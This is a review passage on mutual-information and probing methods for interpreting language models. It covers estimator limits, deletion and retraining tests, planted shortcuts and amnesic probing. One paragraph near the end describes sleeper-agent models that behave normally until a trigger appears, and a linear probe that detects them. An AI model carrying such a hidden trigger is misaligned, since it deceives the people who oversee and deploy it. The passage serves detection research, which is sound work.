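Suppose a word's tag depends only on the word's ending. A self-equitable measure of information about the tag must then be equal for the ending and the whole word. Mutual information meets this requirement because of the data-processing inequality. The ending is a function of the word, so it can't carry more information about the tag than the word does. The word also can't carry more than the ending, because it affects the tag only through the ending.

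The dispute with Reshef's team also shows how much an estimate can depend on its settings. True mutual information is infinite for every noiseless continuous curve, but the team's estimates, made from 320 points on each of several such curves, differed between curves. These differences came from the estimator. For noisy curves, the team used 250 to 1,000 points and a smoothing setting of 6 nearest neighbours, and the estimates depended strongly on the curve's shape. Kinney and Atwal used 5,000 points and 1 nearest neighbour, and found that the estimates closely followed the amount of noise, while MIC depended on the shape.

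In *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (2013), Reshef, Reshef and colleagues still found MIC more equitable than estimates of mutual information across a range of sample sizes and types of noise. In *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014), the team added that it had never claimed that MIC was perfectly equitable. Both sides may be right, because Kinney and Atwal's proof is about true mutual information, while the team's comparisons are about estimates, which are all that researchers who study language models have.

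Guan and colleagues rely on the proof for true mutual information, but what they report is a fitted noise level, which can violate the data-processing inequality. The following example is this reference's own. A word's embedding is a single number $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One layer outputs $x$ and another outputs $x^3$. Either output determines $x$ exactly, so an equitable measure must treat the layers alike. For small noise, the word's score is the logarithm of the layer's derivative divided by the standard deviation of its output, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, the first layer scores 0 bits everywhere. The second has a derivative of $3x^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15}$, so its score at $x=0.5$ is

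$$\log_2\frac{0.75}{3.87}=-2.4\text{ bits}.$$

The score is +1.6 bits at $x=2$ but averages about −2.2 bits over all values of $x$. The method is therefore biased towards the linear layer by about 2.2 bits, although equitability was supposed to prevent bias towards one form of relationship.

Usable information is deliberately not equitable. In the earlier example, a linear classifier could use the product of two numbers but not the numbers themselves, whereas a self-equitable measure would give both the same value. Researchers who want to know what a layer's computation has made accessible need a measure that gives the two different values, so they can't also appeal to equitability.

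### Layers, models, random seeds and settings

A consistent measure should give comparable scores across layers, although the scores can differ because a layer may have discarded information. Guan and colleagues' evidence for comparability is a set of maps in which word information falls with depth. Ma and colleagues' rescaling test on an image classifier is stronger evidence, but it covers only a uniform change of scale. Jiang and colleagues checked consistency across layers on a few example texts, which they describe as a case study. In their larger comparison, how well the scores identified important words depended on the layer. This may reflect a real difference between layers, but it also means that a user who moves the bottleneck to another layer can get a different explanation of the same prediction.

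The best evidence of agreement across models comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues' scores for single examples, which agreed well between four models on one dataset and less well on CoLA. This shows that the same examples tended to be difficult for different models, not that the models' representations held similar information. Guan and colleagues' noise levels are harder to compare across models because they depend on the scale of each model's embeddings.

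Codelength, which Voita and Titov tested with five random seeds, has the best evidence of stability across seeds. MINE can also be repeatable. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* reports standard deviations below 0.2 nats for its MINE estimates over five trials, although repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate. Guan and colleagues' method also uses random draws when fitting the noise, but they show no repeated runs.

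Voita and Titov conclude that measuring codelength doesn't require a search for probe settings. Their ten probes support this for the ranking of ELMo's layers, but the probes differed only in depth and width. Whitney and colleagues reversed such a ranking by changing the amount of data, and the choice of training procedure also affects the codelength. Conklin and colleagues found the same pattern of expansion and compression when they used half as many random directions. The noise bottleneck is sensitive to $\beta$, and Bayesian mutual information is sensitive to the prior when there are few examples.

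Codelength therefore has the broadest evidence of consistency, but that evidence covers only comparisons between layers of a single model with a fixed corpus and training procedure. Nobody has shown that any of these methods is consistent in all four respects.

### A flexible definition and restrictive estimates

Mutual information can be considered flexible because it is defined for any two variables with a joint distribution, whether they are words, labels or vectors, and the definition doesn't depend on layers or tasks. Jiang and colleagues cite Guan and colleagues for the point that it is "unconstrained by model and task".

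But researchers have to add assumptions to estimate it. Guan and colleagues treat the words as independent given the representation and give each word normally distributed noise. The resulting error can go in either direction, so their estimate isn't guaranteed to be a bound. Jiang and colleagues' bottleneck method treats a layer's features as independent and normally distributed, and the error can only raise the average. Probing assumes that some predictor in the probe's family comes close to the true distribution, and the error can only lower the estimate. The direction of the error matters more than how realistic the assumption is, because even an unrealistic assumption can give a valid bound if its error can go in only one direction.

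Bayesian mutual information adds a prior, and methods that cluster representations assume that the clusters preserve the relevant differences. If a cluster mixes noun and verb occurrences of *love*, the estimate loses that distinction even when the original vectors separate them perfectly.

The methods also restrict which models researchers can study. Jiang and colleagues call BERT a black-box model, but they have to insert noise between its layers and learn the masks through the layers above. They criticise gradient-based methods for requiring differentiable activations, but their own method has the same requirement because it learns the masks by gradient descent. Most of the other methods need the model's representations. If a company provides only a model's outputs, word selection is the only method in the table that researchers can use.

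Flexibility can also make a method less consistent. A method that lets users choose the layer, the predictors or the prior can answer more questions, but each choice is another reason two users may get different results for the same model.

### Why nobody can certify a large value

Even with no restrictions on the estimator, a researcher can prove only a limited amount of mutual information from a sample. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 different sentences, each with its own representation. The mutual information between sentence and representation is then the entropy of the sentences, which could be hundreds of bits.

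But the sentences might also have come from a pool of only 50 million equally likely ones. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 sentences, so the chance that any two match is only about 1%. The sample would almost always look the same as one from an unlimited supply. The entropy of the pool is

$$\log_2 50{,}000{,}000\approx25.6\text{ bits},$$

so a method that reported a lower bound above 25.6 bits for such samples would be wrong about 99% of the time if the small pool were the true source. If it must be right at least 99% of the time for every possible source, it can't report more.

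McAllester and Stratos turn this birthday-problem argument into a general theorem. Take any lower bound on mutual information that holds with at least 99% probability for every distribution. For $N\ge50$ independent samples, they prove that with at least 96% probability its value is at most

$$2\ln N+5\text{ nats}.$$

For 25,000 samples, the limit is 25.3 nats, or 36.4 bits. Ten times as much data raises it by 6.6 bits, and reaching 100 bits takes about 92 trillion samples. For KL divergence in general, they prove a stricter limit of $\ln N$. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that, as a result, the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

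Large values can still be estimated under the theorem if a researcher knows something about the distribution. The theorem also does not cover upper bounds. Estimates from the noise bottleneck can therefore reach hundreds of bits without contradicting the theorem, because its users know exactly what noise they added.

The limit doesn't affect probing, because the labels have little entropy. In the eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues studied, the entropy was between 2.73 and 3.61 bits for parts of speech and between 3.64 and 4.48 bits for dependency labels. Even the smallest part-of-speech test set, 412 words of Marathi, would in principle allow a lower bound of up to 24.6 bits. Labels for sentiment, named entities and similar properties also have low entropy, so the limit doesn't affect those probes either. A large representation doesn't change this, since its mutual information with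 the label can't exceed the label's entropy.

Ordinary sampling error remains. If a probe's loss always lies between 0 and $F$ bits, McAllester and Stratos give a margin of error for its cross-entropy of

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the true value lies outside the margin. Suppose the probe gives every tag a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, so that $F=10$. With 95% confidence, the margin is 0.09 bits for the roughly 25,000 English test words and 0.67 bits for the 412 Marathi ones. This is a worst-case margin, though it also assumes that the test words are independent, which words from the same sentence are not. The estimated Marathi gain from BERT was only 0.14 bits.

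Grouping representations also avoids the logarithmic limit, because a small set of groups can't have much entropy. Conklin and colleagues' 100 directions allow at most 6.64 bits. But a table with many groups on both sides needs a lot of data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives how many samples guarantee that a table of observed frequencies is close to the true probabilities:

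$$n\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2^{M_xM_y}-2}{\alpha}.$$

Here $M_x$ and $M_y$ are the numbers of values the two variables can take, $\epsilon$ is the total absolute error over the table, and $\alpha$ is the chance of a larger error. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a table of 16 tags by 10 groups needs about 23,000 samples. A table of 256 prompt codes by 64 later-state codes, the sizes that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used, needs about 2.3 million.

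### Estimators tested on known answers

McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables, for which a formula gives the true mutual information. MINE trains a network to give true pairs higher scores than random pairs. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a network to pick out an item's true partner from a batch. The third estimator, their own, is a difference of entropies. It fits one model that predicts $X$ alone and another that predicts $X$ from $Y$, and subtracts the second cross-entropy from the first. These are the results in nats:

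| True value | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

MINE recovered 62% of the smallest value but only 33% of the largest, so it would badly understate the difference between two layers with high values. CPC's estimate can't exceed the logarithm of its batch size, here $\ln128=4.85$ nats, so it was almost the same when the true value was 18 nats as when it was 106.

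The test also favored the estimators, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, which is impossible when that value is unknown. They report that MINE was highly unstable in other runs. In the results above, their own estimator used normal distributions to model data that were also normally distributed. It did just as well with logistic distributions, but these have a similar bell shape. The hidden states of a language model may be much harder to fit.

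MINE is unstable because of the second term in its formula, the logarithm of the average of $e^F$ over random pairs, where $F$ is the network's score. Suppose one random pair in a million scores 20 and all the others score 0. The true average of $e^F$ is about 486, and its logarithm is 6.2. A sample of 1,000 random pairs has a 99.9% chance of missing the rare pair. If it does, the term is 0 and the estimate is 6.2 nats too high. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that the number of samples needed grows polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality and found that the corrected number grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

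On real text, the difference of entropies gave 120 bits of mutual information for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. With the 68,348 article pairs in the training set, nobody could certify more than about 39 bits, so accepting the 120-bit figure requires trusting the language models used to estimate it. Shuffling the pairs, which should leave no mutual information, gave estimates of −2.4 and −2.6 bits. These errors are small compared with 120 bits, but errors of that size would obscure most of the differences between layers in probing studies.

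*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* uses MINE to show that BERT stores syntax redundantly. The paper estimates how much information a word's representation carries about the word's depth in a parse tree. For the original BERT, the estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half of the representation, 2.6 for the second half and 2.7 for the whole. Since the halves add up to far more than the whole, they appear to carry much of the same information. MINE tends to miss a larger share of larger values, which alone could make the halves add up to more than the whole, but probably not by this much.

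The paper calls MINE's estimate "conservative but tight". The highest estimates were 2.8 nats, for fine-tuned versions of BERT, which is the entropy of about 16 equally common depths. The true mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the depths in the corpus, so counting how often each depth occurs would show whether 2.8 nats is possible. Because depth takes so few values, a probe's cross-entropy could also have given a lower bound on the mutual information without MINE.

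## How the explanations have been tested

Jiang and colleagues complain that Guan and colleagues "lack a quantitative evaluation", and this is largely fair. The 2019 paper reports figures about the models, such as the 81.21% accuracy of the network that reversed strings, but none that measure whether a saliency map is right. Guan and colleagues compared their maps with those of rival methods, judged by eye which showed the clearest pattern, and concluded that theirs were the "most faithful".

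They also use the same maps to judge the models, which is partly circular. They call the Transformer less reasonable than BERT because its map doesn't separate *to* from *bird*. That assumes the map is accurate, but the main evidence for its accuracy is that such maps look reasonable.

Each step of the string-reversal task requires one particular letter of the input, so Guan and colleagues could have scored their map by counting how often it ranked that letter near the top. The score would have been imperfect, since the network made mistakes and may also use other letters to track its position.

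Jiang and colleagues preferred to test explanations by deleting words and observing how the prediction changes. This test would not suit all of the 2019 paper by Guan and colleagues, because their measure concerns what a layer keeps. A layer can keep the word *Friday* even if the prediction doesn't need it, so an accurate map of what the layer keeps could fail a deletion test. The test is more appropriate where Guan and colleagues examine the last vector before the output and list the words that each model uses for prediction.

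Li and colleagues, who adapted the measure for DeepNLPVis, did not fill the gap. They evaluated their tool with case studies and five interviews. They also had the experts set the threshold below which a word counts as irrelevant. The experts looked for a threshold that separated words they thought should matter for business news, such as *ipo* and *spending*, from words like *time* and *can*. Tuning the tool this way makes its explanations more likely to match the experts' expectations, whether or not the model relies on the words they expect.

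### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the criteria they want an explanation to meet and to evaluate faithfulness separately. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically strict.

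An explanation can look wrong and still be faithful to the model. In DeepNLPVis, an expert was surprised that BERT treated *care* as a negative word. He found that the word occurred in 191 negative training examples and only 100 positive ones, often in phrases like "who cares". An explanation can also look right without being faithful. A map that highlights *charm* and *memorable* in a favourable review looks right even if the model is relying on something else.

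Comparing an explanation with words that people have marked, as Paranjape and colleagues did, therefore tests plausibility. Faithfulness tests have to involve the model.

### Deleting words

The degradation test does involve the model. In this test, the noise bottleneck clearly outperformed the competing methods on film reviews and MNLI, but not on news articles.

The main objection is that the shortened texts are unlike anything in the training data. If we delete *bore* from "The film, which opened on Friday, is a bore", the sentence is incomplete. The probability of "unfavourable" might fall because the evidence is gone, or because such sentences are rare in BERT's training data.

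Deleting random words is a partial control. On the matched MNLI test set, random deletion lowered the probability by 0.106, or 28% of the drop that the bottleneck produced. On film reviews, random deletion produced 5% of the bottleneck's drop. But random deletion often removes words like *the*, which may disturb a sentence less than removing its main adjective.

In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) removed the pixels that each attribution method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new classifier on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Because the new classifier was trained on images with missing pixels, a loss of accuracy should come from the missing information, not from the unfamiliar look of the images. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, the original ImageNet classifier had under 1%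 accuracy, but a retrained one had over 60%. Several popular attribution methods were no better than random rankings.

Jiang and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their own test, but they run the original model on the shortened texts without retraining it, so they don't address the problem that retraining was meant to solve.

Retraining has its own weakness because it tests a different model. Suppose the original model relies on *boring* and ignores *dull*, although the two words usually occur together. If we delete *boring* everywhere, the retrained model can learn to use *dull* and lose almost no accuracy. An explanation that marked *boring* as important would then get a bad score, even though it was right about the original model.

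Retraining would also be a problem for the noise bottleneck, because the method uses the target class to choose the noise. In "The acting is good, but the film is a bore", it might delete *bore* if the target is "unfavourable" and *good* if the target is "favourable". A new model could then learn to infer the class from the deletions, predicting "unfavourable" whenever *good* remains.

Two related scores come from ERASER, the benchmark with human-marked rationales. Writing $r$ for the selected words and $x\setminus r$ for the rest of the text,

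$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid r).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words makes the prediction worse. Its sufficiency score is near zero, because those words alone are enough to produce the prediction.

Both scores are easy to improve without improving the explanations. Suppose a model gives the right class a probability of 0.95 for the full text, 0.70 without the selected words and 0.80 with only those words. Its comprehensiveness is 0.25 and its sufficiency is 0.15. Its developer then adds a rule that detects incomplete texts, so that the model gives the right class a probability of 0.05 when a few words are missing and 0.95 when only a few words are left. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.90 and sufficiency falls to a perfect 0, although the model's predictions and explanations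 for complete texts are the same as before.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated inflation of this kind in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Such inflation is mainly a danger when comparing different models. Jiang and colleagues compared attribution methods on one BERT model per dataset, so nobody could have gained an advantage this way, but their scores still depend on how BERT treats incomplete texts.

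### Planting a shortcut

Another approach is to train a model so that the basis for its predictions is known in advance. *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) inserts artificial tokens into some training texts and makes those tokens determine the label. In the simplest case, one token always means "positive" and another "negative". In harder cases, the label depends on two tokens occurring together, or on their order.

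They then checked that the model had learned the rule. A model trained on the altered data should classify new texts by the planted tokens, unlike a model trained on the original data. If the model passes this check, a faithful explanation must rank the planted tokens at the top, and researchers can count how often explanations do so. This test avoids the main objection to deletion tests because the model runs on complete texts of a kind it saw in training.

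Some widely used methods did badly even at finding simple shortcuts. But the size of each word's gradient, which many researchers had considered too crude, worked very well for BERT.

This is indirectly encouraging for Guan and colleagues' measure. For small noise, the measure ranks words by the size of a gradient, as shown earlier. If applied to the model's output score instead of a hidden layer, it would give the same ranking as the method that did well. This inference doesn't cover hidden layers or larger amounts of noise, and it doesn't replace running the test.

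Planted shortcuts are much simpler than most of what a model learns, so a method might find a token that decides the label by itself but fail when the evidence is spread over a whole paragraph.

DeepNLPVis did find shortcuts that nobody had planted. Besides the *dvd* shortcut, an expert noticed that an LSTM using ELMo's representations treated *deceptively* as its most important positive word. That word occurred in 35 positive training examples and one negative one. These cases show that the tool can find real shortcuts, but researchers can't count the ones it misses, as they could with planted shortcuts, because nobody knows how many real ones there were.

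Chen and colleagues also tested L2X on artificial datasets in which only certain known features determined the label, and it ranked those features highly. This kind of test assumes that the trained model uses those features.

### Encoded but not used

Probing needs a different sort of test because a probe can show that a representation contains a property even if the model never uses it. For example, Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that later layers do not use.

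Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can extract properties that a model does not need for its task. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense was the same in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still extract it from the models' representations. Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors. The models also encoded properties that varied at random and had no connection with the answer.

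A representation and a tag can have high mutual information even if the tag has no effect on the output. Better estimates can't determine whether the tag affects the output, because they measure only the relationship between the representation and the tag.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested use directly in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from the representation and watched what happened to the model's behaviour. For a property with two values, a linear probe has a direction $w$, and the method removes the part of the representation $h$ that lies along it:

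$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

If $w$ points along the first coordinate, this sets the first coordinate to zero. The property may still be predictable from other directions, so the method trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer predict the property.

"Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) tested whether BERT uses the linguistic properties that probes can predict from its representations. Removing part-of-speech information sharply reduced BERT's ability to predict words. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made hardly any difference, although probes could predict those boundaries too. A probe's accuracy therefore did not indicate how much the model needed the property.

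Removing many directions could damage a model regardless of what they encode, so they also removed the same number of random directions. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar control, and define a necessity score as the share of its performance that a model loses after a removal. Suppose a model predicts 60% of hidden words correctly, and removing part of speech lowers this to 30%. The necessity score is then 0.5. If removing random directions lowers accuracy only to 54%, a score of 0.1, then most of the damage in the first case comes from losing part of speech or something correlated with it.

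Amnesic probing tries to reduce the usable information available to linear predictors to zero, but mutual information may remain. In the earlier example, a word was a noun if two numbers had the same sign and a verb otherwise. No linear probe can predict this tag, so the method has nothing to remove, even though later layers could compute the tag easily.

Tests can also miss information that a model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that if behaviour doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* found that BERT stores syntax redundantly. The paper trained probes with dropout so that they could not rely on just one copy, and found evidence that models used syntax where earlier tests had missed it.

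Researchers can also swap information instead of deleting it. They run the model on "they love it", take the part of the representation that a probe classifies as "verb", and insert it while the model processes "love is blind". If the output changes as it would for a verb, the model can use that information. Barez and colleagues note that the result may depend on which layer and token position the researcher chooses.

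For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, information only has to be present in a model, and it doesn't matter whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Researchers found a direction for the detector by comparing activations for pairs of prompts, such as one in which the assistant answers "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and one in which it answers "no". The detector had an AUROC of over 99%, even though these pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

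### Scoring written explanations

The measures can also evaluate explanations. Zhu and Rudzicz scored two kinds of explanation for e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. One was the set of words that human annotators had marked as important. The other was a short text by GPT-3.5, which received both sentences and the label and had to complete "The label is … because".

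They turned the sentences and explanations into vectors and estimated two quantities. Relevance is the mutual information between the input and the explanation. Informativeness is the information about the label in the explanation, which they estimated as usable information. These are the results in nats for two of the models that supplied the vectors:

| Explanation | Relevance, OpenAI | Relevance, RoBERTa | Informativeness, OpenAI | Informativeness, RoBERTa |
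|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words | 3.41 | 0.061 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Written text | 2.88 | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.032 |

The choice of vectors matters far more than the type of explanation. Relevance for the same marked words is 56 times as high with OpenAI's vectors as with RoBERTa's.

Zhu and Rudzicz are surprised that all the values are so small, since two vectors of 1,024 binary numbers could share hundreds of nats. They suggest that the dimensions of the vectors are highly correlated. The values also have simpler limits. Their estimate of relevance can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, because it uses the same contrastive method that McAllester and Stratos tested. Informativeness can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is 1.10 nats for three equally common labels.

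Even so, 0.032 nats is only 3% of that maximum. GPT-3.5 was given the label and had to justify it, so a reader should usually be able to guess the label from the text. The low score therefore probably reflects a weak predictor or unsuitable vectors. The negative value also suggests this, because true usable information can't be negative.

A weak predictor might also explain why the written explanations formed tight clusters by label when Zhu and Rudzicz plotted the two scores against each other using RoBERTa's vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that RoBERTa preserves predictive information and keeps the classes apart. But a predictor that ignored the explanations would give the same informativeness score to every example with the same label, which could also produce such clusters.

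They also report a slight trade-off between relevance and informativeness for written explanations but not for marked words. With OpenAI's vectors, however, the rank correlations are almost identical, at −0.056 for written explanations and −0.059 for marked words. The reported contrast depends on the correlation for marked words, whose sign changed with the choice of vectors. A correlation of −0.056 is also too weak to show much about how explanations work.

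To find out what the relevance and informativeness scores measure, researchers compared them with other ratings. For written explanations represented with OpenAI's vectors, word overlap, edit distance and similarity of meaning together explained 57% of the variation in relevance. Another language model's ratings of the reasoning explained only 16% of the variation in informativeness. For explanations made up of marked words, informativeness was negatively correlated with the rated quality of the reasoning.

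A more basic problem with informativeness is that an explanation can reveal the label completely and still explain nothing, as in "The label is contradiction because the sentences contradict each other." Hanjie Chen, Faeze Brahman and colleagues published REV in 2023 to correct for this. It measures how much usable information an explanation adds to a vacuous one that only combines the input and the label. This is the same idea as conditional probing, with the vacuous explanation as the baseline.

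If the baseline states the label outright, no explanation can give an ideal predictor more information about it, so every explanation scores zero. The score is then useful only if the predictor is less than ideal.

REV's developers found that its scores agreed with human judgements of explanations. This suggests that REV measures something people value, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful, because a model could choose an answer for one reason and give another that supports it just as well. In the experiments on e-SNLI, GPT-3.5 justified labels that it had been given, so the scores can't show how any classifier reached those labels.

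### The standards of 2026

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness means that attribution scores match the effects of interventions, such as replacing part of a representation. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and stability is whether the explanation holds under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed. Causal validity means that the identified parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. Human interpretability means that people can use the explanation.

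For attribution faithfulness, they suggest correlating a method's scores with the measured effects. Jiang and colleagues' scores are in bits and their effects are changes in probability, so the two could be compared only by correlation or ranking, not by size. The deletion test checks something similar, but each step deletes more words without restoring the earlier ones, so it doesn't measure each word's effect separately.

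One stability measure is the range of a result across settings divided by its average. For Voita and Titov's ten probes on ELMo's first layer, it is about 0.04 for the variational code and 0.10 for the online code. The formula would not work for Pimentel and colleagues' gains because they can be close to zero or negative.

One measure of human interpretability is how much more often people fix a model's errors with the explanation than without it. The evaluation of DeepNLPVis had no comparison group, so this measure cannot be calculated for it.

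The survey also advises researchers who use probes to report control tasks, choose the simplest adequate probe, look at trends across layers, and repeat the work with different seeds and data. They should use interventions to test whether the model needs a property that the probe detects, and should not present the property's presence as evidence that the model uses it. A low probe score does not show that a property is absent. Barez and colleagues recommend probing mainly as a way to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

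Barez and colleagues prefer simple probes, which conflicts with Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best one. Barez and colleagues warn that a complex probe may construct a property out of noise. This can't happen with enough new test data, because no probe can predict a property better than the information in the representation allows. They suspect that small test sets are to blame, so a larger test set would be a more direct remedy than a simpler probe.

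None of the main information-theoretic methods has been through all five kinds of test:

| Method | Passed | Failed or inconclusive | Not reported by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on input words (Guan and colleagues) | Rescaling, in the version for images | Maps judged by eye; scores depend on the scale of the embeddings | Deletion, planted shortcuts, repeated seeds |
| DeepNLPVis (Li and colleagues) | Found real faults in training data | Small gains in accuracy, with no comparison group | Deletion, planted shortcuts |
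| Noise bottleneck (Jiang and colleagues) | Deletion on film reviews and MNLI | Deletion on news articles; small lead on RTE | Retraining, planted shortcuts |
| Word selection (L2X) | Known answers on artificial data; original model usually agreed when given only the chosen words | Human agreement, which does not test faithfulness | Retraining, planted shortcuts in real text |
| Mutual information by probing (Pimentel and colleagues) | Comparison with context-free vectors on dependency labels | Six negative gains on part of speech | Removing the property |
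| Codelength (Voita and Titov) | Random labels, random networks, several probes and seeds | Ranking of layers can reverse with little data | Removing the property |
| Bayesian mutual information (Pimentel and Cotterell) | Random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText, as predicted | Negative values with little data may come from the approximation | Removing the property |
| Conditional probing (Hewitt and colleagues) | Separated word identity from context | Small differences are within training error | Removing the property |
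| Soft groups (Conklin and colleagues) | Other datasets, fewer directions | Correlation with benchmark scores, which may not be causal | Changing the representations |
| Codes for planning (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Comparison with decoy paths | Validation that arbitrary codes would also pass | Untrained network, changing the representations |
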